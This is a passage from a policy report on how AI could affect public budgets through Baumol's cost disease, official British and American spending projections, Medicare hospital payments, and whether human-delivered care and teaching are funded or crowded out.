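Korinek and Lockwood would reconsider taxing AI capital if AI systems came to run companies by themselves and reinvested nearly everything they earned, because consumption taxes would then bring in little. In a simple model of that economy, the best tax on such capital is about 4 per cent a year. Readers weighing advice against taxing data centres may want to know that Korinek sits unpaid on the economic advisory council of Anthropic, an AI company. But the argument against taxing investment is standard in public finance, and he and Lockwood say that Anthropic had no input into their analysis.

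Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so consumption taxes can weigh more heavily on them. Governments can offset this through benefits, or by taxing each household's total spending (its income minus its savings) at rates that rise with the amount spent. Korinek and Lockwood also suggest that governments buy shares in AI companies through state-owned investment funds, known as sovereign wealth funds. The public would receive some of the income from capital directly. If AI produced smaller gains than expected, the fund's returns would be small, but so would the shift of income it was meant to offset.

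Their advice works less well for countries that use a lot of AI but own little of it, because a national consumption tax does not reach profits that leave the country and are spent elsewhere. In the foreign ownership scenarios of Bastani and colleagues, taxing capital where companies use it reduces the rise in the deficit from 2.9 to 0.8 per cent of value added under demand-responsive provision. They do not model the investment that such a tax might drive away. For a small European country, taxing the exceptional profits that foreign AI companies earn there could be a better compromise, but other countries would have to agree on where those profits arise.

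## Reading the official projections for Britain and the United States

Government forecasters publish spending projections for 30 or 50 years ahead, and many of these contain an assumption about the cost disease under another name. The assumption is that spending on a service will grow faster than GDP even after allowing for an ageing population. British forecasters call the extra growth "other cost pressures", and American ones call it "additional cost growth". Whether AI appears to help in a projection also depends on what happens to the service's budget when the rest of the economy grows faster.

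### Health spending in Britain

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official fiscal forecaster, projects in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) that public spending on health will rise from 8.4 per cent of GDP in 2030–31 to 13.5 per cent in 2075–76 if policy does not change. After inflation, spending grows by 2.5 per cent a year. The table breaks this growth into its parts, using the OBR's 2024 analysis to divide up the other cost pressures. The last column subtracts GDP growth of about 1.5 per cent a year from the income effect, to show what raises health spending as a share of GDP.

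| Cause | Points of yearly real growth | Effect on growth in health's share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing and other demographic change | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Higher incomes | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Other cost pressures | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| *of which* Baumol effect | about 0.75 | +0.75 |
| *of which* more chronic illness | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| *of which* remainder, including some new technology | about 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total (rounded) | 2.5 | about +1.1 |

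The income effect lowers health spending as a share of GDP because the OBR assumes that each 1 per cent of GDP growth raises demand for health care by only 0.8 per cent. Without ageing or other cost pressures, that share would slowly fall.

The main cause of rising spending differs between the two columns. The Cato Institute's *The NHS and Not State Pensions to Blame for Looming Fiscal Crisis* calls Baumol's cost disease the biggest cost pressure in the projection. This is true of spending as a share of GDP, which matters more for tax rates, but higher incomes add more to spending in pounds than the cost disease does.

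#### How the OBR estimates the Baumol effect

OECD research on advanced economies links each 1 per cent of productivity growth in the whole economy to 0.48 per cent more real health spending. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2024) multiplies expected productivity growth of 1.5 per cent a year by that 0.48, which gives 0.72 percentage points a year, or almost three-quarters of the other cost pressures.

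British data roughly support that figure. Since 1995–96, productivity has grown by about 0.7 per cent a year in health care and 1.2 per cent in the whole economy, a gap of 0.5 percentage points. The OBR's method would have predicted 0.48 × 1.2, or about 0.6.

The split between the Baumol effect and the income effect is less certain than their total, because productivity growth raises wages and incomes together. The OBR called its breakdown illustrative, and it assumes that these two effects already include most of the cost of new medical technology. If new treatments account for some of the 0.72 points, AI that makes hospitals more efficient would remove less of it.

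#### What AI could take off the total

In the OBR's scenario with none of the other cost pressures, health spending reaches only about 9 per cent of GDP in 2075–76. This scenario could come about through better technology or governments holding down costs. AI is unlikely to remove all of these pressures, since they include rising chronic illness.

A smaller improvement is easy to work out, though the following calculation is not the OBR's. Suppose AI removed half of the Baumol part every year. Half of 0.75 is 0.375, so health spending would grow by 2.125 per cent a year instead of 2.5. Over the 45 years from 2030–31:

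13.5 × (1.02125 ÷ 1.025)<sup>45</sup> ≈ 11.4 per cent of GDP

The saving is about 2.1 per cent of GDP, or roughly £65 billion a year in an economy of today's size. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

| What AI does to health costs | Health spending in 2075–76 |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the baseline | 13.5% of GDP |
| Cuts unit cost by 7%, once | 12.6% |
| Removes half of the Baumol part every year | 11.4% |
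| Removes all of the Baumol part every year | 9.7% |

A single 7 per cent saving would be an excellent result for a hospital, but it would lower the final figure by less than one percentage point of GDP. Reaching 11.4 per cent would take a much smaller gain every year for 45 years. If staff make up 70 per cent of costs, the health service would have to use about 0.5 per cent fewer staff hours per patient each year, on top of the improvements already in the baseline, and cut its wage bill to match. American clinicians saved 2 per cent of their working hours with AI scribes. Even if every member of staff saved as much, that would provide less than four years of the required reductions.

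The target sounds less daunting when expressed as productivity growth. The OBR's 2024 assumptions imply that health care productivity grows by about 0.8 per cent a year. Halving the Baumol part would require about 1.1 per cent, and removing it 1.5 per cent. Both rates are below the English NHS's target of 2 per cent but well above the NHS's past average. The OBR points out that health productivity grew faster than productivity in the economy as a whole in every year between 2010–11 and 2016–17, but those were very weak years for the rest of the economy.

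The calculation also assumes that lower costs don't lead the NHS to provide more care. With the elasticity of 0.67 that Bastani and colleagues use for European public services, patients would benefit from extra treatment, but the Treasury would keep only a third of the saving. Spending would reach about 12.8 per cent of GDP instead of 11.4.

The cost disease could also turn out worse than the OBR expects. In its 2024 projections, health spending reached 14.5 per cent of GDP by 2073–74. Spending reached 10.7 per cent if health productivity grew as fast as productivity in the whole economy, and 20.1 per cent if health productivity did not grow at all. The difference between the last two figures is larger, as a share of GDP, than Britain's public health budget today.

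### Why education has no Baumol effect in the projection

The OBR expects fewer children, so it projects that education will take only 3.4 per cent of GDP by 2075–76, down from 4.3 per cent in 2030–31. It does not add a Baumol effect to this projection. Health spending has risen as a share of GDP for decades, but education spending has not. The OBR suggests that governments may have had more ways to control the cost of schools, such as larger classes.

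The OBR's projection for British schools allows for the cost disease, although it doesn't list it separately. The OBR holds spending per pupil roughly constant as a share of GDP, so it rises as the economy grows. By 2075–76, real spending per pupil is about 1.9 times its level in 2030–31. Real wages rise by nearly as much, so most of that increase would go on paying the same number of teachers per pupil. The OBR explains in a footnote that, in areas other than health, assuming a constant share of GDP implicitly covers such pressures.

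AI could therefore save money in schools too. If it lowered the cost per pupil by an extra 0.5 per cent every year for 45 years, education would take about 2.7 per cent of GDP instead of 3.4. But schools would have to employ fewer teachers per pupil than they otherwise would. Tools that only shorten planning and marking don't change how many teachers are needed to cover the timetable.

Falling pupil numbers may save less than the OBR assumes, because a class that shrinks from 28 pupils to 25 still needs a teacher. The OBR plans to examine this in 2027, along with whether to give education its own Baumol effect. Adding the same 0.72 percentage points a year as in health would raise projected education spending in 2075–76 from 3.4 to about 4.7 per cent of GDP. That is probably too high, because the existing method already allows for rising wages.

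Social care has no such effect in the projection either, mainly because councils can limit who qualifies for it.

### What faster growth would do to Britain's debt

The OBR also tests a scenario in which productivity across the whole economy grows faster, and names a larger effect from AI as one possible reason. In its baseline, productivity grows by an average of 1.4 per cent a year. In the faster scenario, it grows by about 0.4 percentage points more each year, which makes the economy almost 17 per cent larger by 2075–76 than in the baseline.

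The table compares this scenario with the one in which health has no other cost pressures. The last column shows how much the budget would have to improve, immediately and permanently, to keep debt at about 95 per cent of GDP in 2075–76. The OBR thinks governments would almost certainly act before debt rose this far, so these scenarios are not forecasts.

| Scenario | Spending before interest, 2075–76 | Debt, 2075–76 | Budget improvement needed |
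|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49% of GDP | 300% of GDP | 3.8% of GDP |
| Faster growth, with most of the gain not spent | about 44% | 180% | 1.8% |
| Faster growth, with spending keeping its share of GDP | 49% | slightly below 300% | – |
| No other cost pressures in health | 44% | 190% | 1.8% |

Faster growth lowers debt by about 120 per cent of GDP if governments don't spend the gain, and only slightly if they do. In the row where they don't spend it, public employees' pay, pensions and benefits rise with earnings, but a country that is 17 per cent richer buys no more medicines and employs no more nurses or teachers than in the baseline. This is close to what Bastani and colleagues call fixed provision, and the row where spending keeps its share of GDP is close to what they call demand-responsive provision.

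Past behaviour suggests that governments would spend most of the gain. In the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Laura Gardiner, the OBR's chief of staff, said that spending on public services had mostly kept up with growth in the second half of the twentieth century. The OBR regards the 120 per cent reduction as a likely upper limit.

The OBR's own health formula from 2024 supports this. When the economy grows by an extra 1 per cent, the income effect adds 0.8 per cent to health spending and the Baumol effect adds 0.48, so health spending grows by an extra 1.28 per cent, faster than the economy. Applying this to the extra 0.4 points of growth gives health spending of about 14.2 per cent of GDP in 2075–76, compared with 13.5 in the baseline. To get the large fall in debt, a government would have to provide much less care than people had come to expect at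 that level of income.

The table's last column is the most useful comparison for a finance ministry. Ending the other cost pressures in health would help the budget as much as faster economy-wide growth and decades of restraint combined. Voters would also accept it more easily if it came from higher productivity, because patients would get the same care for less money.

#### How much growth AI would have to add

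David Miles, one of the OBR's senior forecasters, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that productivity would have to grow by roughly 2.2 per cent a year to keep debt stable, "and we would have to not spend it all". That is 0.8 points above the baseline, a gap equal to the OBR's most optimistic estimate of what AI could add each year and four times its central estimate of 0.2 points for the next decade. The baseline already includes some effect from AI, so even the optimistic estimate might fall a little short.

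The OBR drew these figures from a literature that mostly predates the AI systems of 2026, so its range may be too narrow. In an extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, the American economy grows by more than 15 per cent in 2030. But relying on such growth would be risky, because if British productivity kept growing as slowly as it has since 2009, the budget would need to improve by 8.6 per cent of GDP.

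Growth from AI might also bring in less tax than other growth. The OBR illustrates this with a scenario in which wages and salaries fall from 40 to 20 per cent of GDP by 2075–76 and profits replace them. It puts the average tax rate at 46 per cent on wages and 27 per cent on profits, so the government loses 19 pence for each pound that shifts from wages to profits. A shift of 20 per cent of GDP would reduce tax revenue by 3.8 per cent of GDP. By coincidence, removing the whole Baumol effect from health would save the same amount.

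The OBR calls this scenario highly stylised, and chose a fall in wages near the upper end of what researchers have considered. The scenario also keeps GDP at its baseline level, so it leaves out the growth that so much automation would presumably bring. Labour's share of British income has been stable since the mid-1980s, despite the spread of computers.

### American projections

American estimates of AI's effect on the federal budget mostly concern economy-wide growth and contain little about productivity in hospitals or schools. State and local governments pay for most American public schooling, so a federal projection would miss most of the cost disease in education.

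*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes four scenarios for the next 30 years. They start from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projections, which already assume that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade.

| Scenario | Extra total factor productivity growth | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income |
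|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points a year | None | Everyone, in proportion to income |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth |
| Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth |
| Permanent displacement | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth |

With shared gains, the economy is 16 per cent larger after three decades, and federal debt reaches about 136 per cent of GDP instead of 175. The difference would offset about half of the rise the CBO expects.

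Only 2 of those 39 points come from higher tax revenue relative to GDP, and another 7 from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. The other 30 points come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. Much of this reflects rules and forecasting methods:

- Social Security pensions rise only with prices once a person has retired, so retired people fall behind workers.
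- Fewer people are poor enough to qualify for Medicaid.
- The budgets that Congress sets each year, including those for education and veterans' health care, rise only with inflation for the first ten years. They fall from 6.1 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 per cent in 2056.

If a veterans' hospital's budget rises only with prices, and wages grow faster than prices, the hospital can afford fewer nurses each year. Unless its productivity improves enough to make up for the lost staff, care will be cut, and that cut would appear in the projection as a benefit of AI.

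Dynan and colleagues recognise this danger and warn that the budget improvement may be partly an illusion. They note that yearly spending outside defence has not trended down relative to GDP in six decades. Interest rates are also uncertain. Like the CBO, they assume that when growth speeds up, rates rise by about as much as productivity growth does. If rates did not move, debt would be a further 12 per cent of GDP lower.

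#### Medicare in the CBO's method

For Medicare, the CBO assumes that spending per person grows in the long run as fast as GDP per person plus the additional cost growth. If AI makes the average American 10 per cent richer, projected spending per patient is eventually about 10 per cent higher. The projection therefore allows for the cost disease. But it does not separate spending on more care from spending on higher wages, so unlike the OBR's figures, it does not show how much of the total comes from the cost disease.

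If AI made hospitals themselves more productive, the CBO would have to lower its assumption about additional cost growth. That assumption, rather than the GDP forecast, indicates whether the CBO expects AI to relieve the cost disease in medicine.

#### Larger and smaller estimates

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, the Brookings working paper by Ben Harris, Neil Mehrotra and William Overcash, looks only ten years ahead but assumes a much larger, once-in-a-generation boost to productivity. The boost alone would cut the yearly deficit from about 6 to 2 per cent of GDP, but side effects could leave it above 4 per cent. These side effects are longer lives, people leaving the workforce, income moving to capital, higher interest rates and an arms race in military AI, and do not include higher pay for hospital staff.

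The paper also models a productivity boost focused on health. But the assumption about GDP growth has by far the largest effect on its results, so the range of deficits mainly reflects uncertainty about growth.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, published a more moderate estimate in May 2026. It assumed that labour productivity would grow by 2.5 per cent a year, the median expectation in a survey of economists, according to Fortune (2026). *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026) reports that this would cut the deficit by 1.6 per cent of GDP by 2035. The cut shrinks to 0.8 per cent of GDP if some people leave the workforce and the government spends money on helping displaced workers. In the Budget Lab's most optimistic scenario, which combines strong productivity growth with no mass unemployment, federal debt stops rising as a share of the economy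 (Axios, *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*, 2026).

Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that the Budget Lab returned to the question in July and again found a limited improvement, because income would move from workers to capital, which is taxed more lightly.

Gaudette and Moller made their own, lower estimate by combining the CBO's rules of thumb with a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. They estimated that AI would make the economy about 1.9 per cent larger by 2035 and reduce federal debt by roughly $435 billion. That reduction is small relative to the existing debt, which is already about 100 per cent of GDP.

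### How Medicare pays hospitals

One American rule could make AI-driven growth elsewhere appear to cure the cost disease in hospitals. Medicare raises the prices it pays hospitals each year, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 subtracts an adjustment for productivity from that rise:

growth in payments = growth in hospitals' input prices − average growth in the economy's total factor productivity over ten years

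Input prices include the wages of nurses and other staff. A hospital's actual costs per treatment grow differently:

growth in unit cost = growth in hospitals' input prices − growth in the hospital's own total factor productivity

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves the economy's productivity growth minus the hospital's. This is a version of Baumol's productivity gap, so the rule in effect pays hospitals as though they did not have the cost disease. The rule also applies to nursing homes and home care agencies, but doctors' fees follow a different one.

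Suppose input prices rise by 3 per cent a year, and productivity grows by 1 per cent in the economy and 0.4 per cent in a hospital. Medicare's payments then rise by 2 per cent and the hospital's unit cost by 2.6 per cent, so costs grow 0.6 points a year faster than payments. The next table adds half a point of productivity growth from AI.

| Where AI raises productivity growth by 0.5 points | Growth in payments | Growth in unit cost | Yearly shortfall |
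|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.0% | 2.6% | 0.6 points |
| In the economy, but not the hospital | 1.5% | 2.6% | 1.1 points |
| In both | 1.5% | 2.1% | 0.6 points |
| In the hospital, with little effect on the economy's average | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.1 points |

For simplicity, the table keeps input prices the same in every row. If AI also raised wages, input prices would rise faster, but payments and costs would both go up by the same amount, so the shortfall would not change.

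The squeeze would build up slowly because the rule uses a ten-year average. If AI added half a point a year to the economy's productivity growth and nothing to the hospital's, Medicare's payments after 30 years would be about 12 per cent lower, relative to the hospital's costs, than without AI. A projection that followed the rule exactly would show this as a saving for taxpayers, although treating a patient would take as many hours of work as before.

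Hospitals could respond by charging private insurers more, employing fewer nurses or accepting fewer Medicare patients. Medicare's trustees, who report on its finances every year, have long warned that providers may not be able to raise productivity fast enough to absorb the adjustment. They have therefore published an alternative projection in which Congress gradually relaxes the adjustment and spending is higher.

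A 1997 formula was meant to hold down doctors' fees, but from 2003 onwards Congress repeatedly blocked the cuts it required, and in 2015 it abolished the formula. If AI made the rest of the economy much more productive than hospitals, Congress would also face growing pressure to relax the hospital rule. Analysts who count on the rule's savings should therefore check whether hospitals are becoming productive enough to operate under it.

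## Whether human-delivered care and teaching would be funded or crowded out

A government can balance its budget and still leave patients and pupils with less of a nurse's or teacher's time. Something else may crowd that time out, by taking its money or its place, and this can happen in three ways:

- **Budget displacement:** health spending grows so fast that other services, such as universities and libraries, get less.
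- **Staff replacement:** a hospital or school uses AI for work that people used to do.
- **Public withdrawal:** the government supports fewer people, and those who can afford it buy a carer's or tutor's time themselves.

AI could reduce human-delivered services in one sector and increase them in another. For example, if hospitals used AI to employ fewer people, there might be more money for universities.

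### Health spending and other services

By 2028–29, health will take 49 per cent of the day-to-day service spending that Westminster controls in Britain, up from 34 per cent in 2009–10, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Britain is turning into a National Health State* (2025). The Institute for Fiscal Studies puts health's share of a broader total at 41 per cent in 2028–29, up from 26 per cent in 2000–01.

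Health's share of spending could have risen without displacing other services if they had stayed the same size, but some of them shrank. Between 2009–10 and 2028–29, real funding per person rises by 36 per cent for health and falls by 16 per cent for justice and 50 per cent for housing, communities and local government. The last figure overstates the cut to councils' budgets, because councils also raise their own taxes. The King's Fund's *Social care 360* puts their overall spending power in 2025–26 about 9 per cent below its 2010–11 level.

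These cuts might have happened even if health spending had grown more slowly, since the governments of the 2010s wanted to reduce total spending. American states offer a better test, because there are 50 of them and nearly all must balance their budgets. States share the cost of Medicaid and fund public universities. Orszag and Kane (2003), in *Higher Education Spending*, estimated that each extra dollar a state spent on Medicaid reduced its university funding by six or seven cents. At that rate, the rise in Medicaid spending from about $125 to $245 per resident between 1988 and 1998 would explain about $8 of the $10 fall in university funding per resident.

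Public universities raised tuition fees, but not by enough to keep up with private ones. Between 1981 and 2001, their professors' salaries fell by 16 to 24 per cent relative to those at private universities, and each professor had relatively more students.

Douglas Webber's later estimate, in Education Next's *Higher Ed, Lower Spending*, is close to Orszag and Kane's. An extra dollar of welfare spending per resident, much of it on Medicaid, was associated with up to $2.44 less university funding per student. Because there are roughly 30 residents for every student at a public university, that amounts to up to about eight cents less university funding for each dollar of welfare spending. Webber calls his analysis an accounting exercise and warns against reading it as cause and effect.

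Both estimates suggest that displacement is real but limited, since more than 90 cents of each extra dollar came from somewhere other than universities. The cost disease also explains only part of Medicaid's growth, because Congress and the courts extended the program to more people. The federal government paid nearly the whole cost of a further expansion after 2014, and the economists Jonathan Gruber and Benjamin Sommers found no evidence of cuts to education, according to the Mercatus Center. Their estimates are imprecise but fit the idea that universities lose money mainly when the state itself has to pay.

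Lower health costs could therefore help other services a great deal. If AI removed half of the Baumol effect from British health care every year, the saving would reach 2.1 per cent of GDP by 2075–76, more than half of the education budget the OBR projects for that year.

### AI in place of staff

The Swedish breast-screening trial is still the best evidence that AI can safely replace some clinical work, and few other cases have been measured this well.

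An NHS trust in Cambridgeshire began offering patients with back pain an AI physiotherapy service from Flok Health. In 2025 the trust reported that its waiting list for back pain had more than halved and that physiotherapists had more time for other patients. The trust had no comparison group, but this is an example of AI taking over treatment without anyone losing their job.

Other attempts went less well. In 2025 students on a coding course at the University of Staffordshire complained to the Guardian that much of their teaching consisted of AI-generated slides, sometimes read out by an AI voice. They said they could have asked ChatGPT themselves. Nobody has published evidence on whether they learned less. In 2023 an American eating disorders charity decided to close its helpline, staffed mainly by volunteers, but keep its chatbot. It soon had to withdraw the chatbot for giving users dieting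 advice.

Users can also replace staff with AI, even if no manager decides to. Chegg, an American company that sells homework help, cut 45 per cent of its workforce in October 2025 and blamed AI and a loss of visitors from Google.

Nurses have objected to software from Hippocratic AI that calls patients before and after treatment. The company first advertised the software at $9 an hour, compared with about $40 for a nurse, and later dropped the comparison. In 2025 Oregon barred AI from using the title "nurse", and Illinois banned it from providing therapy. Oregon's law helps patients know whether they are dealing with a nurse, but it doesn't require hospitals to employ any particular number of nurses.

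These cases do not yet amount to widespread replacement, and American health and social care is still adding jobs. But total employment can grow while patients get less time with staff, so job figures alone cannot show whether human-delivered care is being crowded out.

### Public withdrawal from social care in England

English councils have reduced support for older people, and AI was not the cause. Social care covers help with tasks such as washing and dressing, and unlike the NHS it is free only to people with few assets. The number of older people using publicly funded community services fell by 26 per cent between 2009–10 and 2012–13, according to Housing LIN's *Focus On*. In a newer series that covers all long-term care, The King's Fund reports that the number of people fell from 587,000 in 2015–16 to 529,000 in 2021–22, then partly recovered to 576,000 in 2024–25. The number of people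 aged 65 and over rose from 9.5 million in 2014 to 11 million in 2024, according to the Health Foundation's *Social care funding* (2024).

The share of older people who received public support at some point in the year fell from 6.0 per cent in 2015–16 to 5.2 per cent in 2024–25. Hoddinott (2025), in *Adult social care across England*, found a much larger fall over a longer period, from 8.2 per cent in 2003–04 to 3.6 per cent in 2023–24. His figures are lower, probably because they count people on a single date.

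Better health explains little of this. The share of older people living at home who needed help with everyday tasks fell only from 23 to 22 per cent between 2014 and 2018, according to the Nuffield Trust's *The decline of publicly funded social care for older adults* (2023).

#### How higher costs led to less care

Councils' spending on long-term care rose by 17.1 per cent in real terms between 2019–20 and 2023–24. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2025* calculates that spending would have fallen by 8.0 per cent if the fees councils paid to care providers had stayed the same. Fees must therefore have risen by about 27 per cent (1.171 ÷ 0.92), and councils paid more in total for less care.

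Government policy caused much of the rise in care fees that looks like the cost disease. The legal minimum wage, which many care workers earn, rose by 32.7 per cent in real terms between 2015–16 and 2025–26, while average earnings across the economy rose by about 6 per cent. If care workers' pay had risen only as fast as average earnings, as in Baumol's model, fees would have risen far less.

Councils also saved money because ministers have kept the means-test limit at £23,250 since 2010–11. Anyone with assets above that limit has to pay for their own care. If the limit had risen with prices, it would have been £33,654 in 2024–25.

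People who pay for their own care are charged on average 40 per cent more than councils for the same service, according to *Baroness Casey* (2026), from the Casey Commission, an official inquiry into social care. These self-funders made up 39 per cent of care home residents in 2021–22. If that premium applied to all of them, and homes charged everyone the same price without changing their total income, councils would pay about 16 per cent more. The public budget therefore understates what care costs.

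People who can't pay for care often depend on their families. Hoddinott found that each percentage point fall in council-provided care was associated with a 0.6 point rise in unpaid care. The number of people in England giving 20 to 49 hours of unpaid care a week rose from 721,100 in 2011 to 969,800 in 2021. Unpaid care looks like a saving to a finance ministry, but some of those carers have given up paid work.

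Councils responsible for adults' and children's social care spent 61 per cent of their revenue on it in 2023–24, up from 57 per cent in 2015–16. The King's Fund says councils cut spending on roads, libraries and leisure to pay for it.

The recovery since 2021–22 shows that governments can reverse the withdrawal. Councils got more money, and care providers filled vacancies by recruiting abroad. But the OBR projects that adult social care will still cost only 1.8 per cent of GDP in 2075–76, compared with 1.2 per cent in 2030–31, partly because it expects means-testing and eligibility limits to keep holding costs down.

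AI could make human-delivered care harder to fund. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, higher pay for care workers raises a care home's cost per place by 24 per cent. A council whose budget rose only with inflation could then pay for 19 per cent fewer places.

### Whether people prefer a human being

Most experiments suggest that patients and pupils prefer a person to an AI, even when the AI does equally well. Losing human contact would matter less if they were happy with AI.

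Chiara Longoni and her colleagues offered about 200 Boston University students a free stress assessment. Forty per cent signed up when told a doctor would do it, but only 26 per cent when told a computer would, although the researchers described both as equally accurate. In a related experiment, people would pay more to switch from a computer to a human than the other way round.

The preference seems to depend partly on whether people think a human is responding. In nine experiments with more than 6,000 people, Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and their colleagues showed participants sympathetic AI-written replies. Participants rated the same kind of reply as more supportive when they thought a person had written it. When they wanted someone to care about their feelings, they usually chose a human. A hospital that replaced nurses with software could therefore leave patients feeling less supported,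 even if the software's replies were just as good.

For medical decisions, people may care more about who is responsible than about who does the work. In a survey, about 1,000 Danes chose between versions of medical AI, and the most important feature to them was that a doctor made the final decision. Software that drafts a diagnosis might satisfy them if a doctor was still responsible for it.

Good estimates of what people would pay for human-delivered care or teaching are rare. During the pandemic, Esteban Aucejo, Jacob French and Basit Zafar asked students at Arizona State University how likely they were to enrol under different conditions and prices. The answers implied that students would pay about 4 per cent of the annual net cost of university for teaching in person instead of online, and 8 per cent for social life on campus. But the online classes also had human teachers, so students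 might pay more to avoid being taught by AI alone.

The experiments fit the shift towards human relationships that Diane Coyle predicts in her Bennett School of Public Policy essay, but they mostly record a single choice by people with little experience of the alternative. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, participants used it for four weeks and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist. They had volunteered to use a chatbot, so the average patient might like it less, but the result suggests that the preference for humans can weaken as people use chatbots, at least for conversation. Nobody has followed people for years to see whether that preference disappears.

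### People who now get no help

For many people the alternative to AI is a long wait or no care at all. The trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, compared users with people on a waiting list, which is a fair comparison where therapists are scarce. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent, far more than among those still waiting. This doesn't show that the chatbot is as good as a therapist, and researchers were monitoring the conversations for safety during the trial.

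AI can also lead more people to seek help from human staff. A study of 129,400 patients in England's NHS talking therapy services found that referrals rose by 15 per cent where patients could refer themselves through the chatbot Limbic, compared with 6 per cent in similar services without it. Referrals from ethnic minorities rose by 29 per cent. Limbic employees worked on the study, but the result is plausible because some people find it easier to admit a problem to a chatbot first. The extra patients still needed therapists, so the chatbot raised demand for staff.

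The argument is weaker for social care. In 2021–22, 27 per cent of older people's requests to English councils ended with no care. According to Age UK's *2 million older people now have some unmet need for social care*, 640,000 older people struggle to bathe and 600,000 to get in or out of bed. A chatbot might keep them company or tell them which benefits to claim, but they would still need a person to help with these tasks.

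A cheap AI service could also become an excuse for not providing a human one. If a council counts chatbot users as people it has helped, its figures will improve even if nobody gets more care. Whether AI adds to human help or replaces it depends on what the government does with its budget afterwards.

### What governments could do

Raising taxes lets everyone share in better services, and the increase need not be large. In the European model of Bastani and colleagues, adding about one percentage point to consumption tax closes the gap. But more money does not guarantee more care: higher fees absorbed English councils' funding increases. Taxes work best if the government also checks how many people the money will support.

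**Holding provision fixed** improves the budget and leaves people free to spend their rising incomes as they like. Bastani and colleagues suggest that unmet demand could lead to more privately financed services. But people with low incomes could not buy them. Ministers might also mistakenly hold the budget fixed instead of the service, which would then shrink as unit costs rise.

Governments could charge fees. Bergh distinguishes topping up, where people pay extra for a better version of a public service, from paying twice, where they pay taxes and then buy a separate private service. Topping up may keep better-off people loyal to the public system. He cites a study in which people with private health insurance were less willing to support public health spending, though they may have felt that way before they bought it. The case against fees is that they divide patients by income and can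 deter people who need care. Charging for extras does less harm than charging for basic care. In an American experiment in the 1970s and early 1980s, families who paid most of their medical bills spent about 30 per cent less than those with free care, and cut useful treatment as much as unnecessary treatment.

A legal minimum for human staffing stops managers from cutting staff to save money before anyone knows whether AI can do the work. In 2016, the Australian state of Queensland set a minimum number of nurses per patient in some hospitals. Deaths there fell relative to other hospitals, and shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice what the extra nurses cost. But a minimum can cost more than it saves elsewhere, and it can prevent useful changes. In 2024, the United States adopted a rule requiring about three and a half hours of nursing care per nursing home resident per day,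 but a court struck it down in 2025 before those hours became compulsory. A minimum makes most sense where people need someone present, such as in a care home at night. It would have made less sense in Swedish breast screening, where it could have blocked a safe saving.

**Reserving freed time for patients and pupils** gives people more of what they seem to value, and staff may accept AI more readily if it doesn't threaten their jobs, but it gives up the cash saving. The time freed can be small. Halving an Italian ward nurse's record-keeping would free about 20 minutes of an eight-hour shift, or three to four minutes for each of six patients. Managers would have to measure contact time before and after AI is introduced, or other tasks would probably fill those minutes. A hospital that needs to save money could reserve half the freed time for patients and use the rest to lower its costs.

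### Figures that would show what is happening

Each kind of crowding out would appear in different figures, and each has an innocent explanation to rule out.

| What may be happening | Figures to compare | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget displacement | Real spending per user of other services, in places with fast and slow health spending growth | Spending per user falls most where health spending grows fastest | The other services have become more efficient |
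| Staff replacement | Minutes of contact with staff per patient or pupil, results, and waits to reach a person | Contact falls and results or waits get worse | Staff have dropped paperwork or contact that people did not want |
| Public withdrawal | Share of people with a given need who get public support, private spending and unpaid care | Public support falls while private spending and unpaid care rise | Fewer people need help |

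National averages can hide a withdrawal of public care in some areas. In 2023–24, the share of older people receiving public long-term care ranged from 2.0 per cent in one English council area to 8.8 per cent in another. Differences in poverty and disability explain some of this variation, but Hoddinott also found lower rates in areas with larger older populations, which suggests that councils there ration care more strictly. A government that wants to know whether AI is widening such differences should publish data on contact time and access by income and area, starting before the software is in use.
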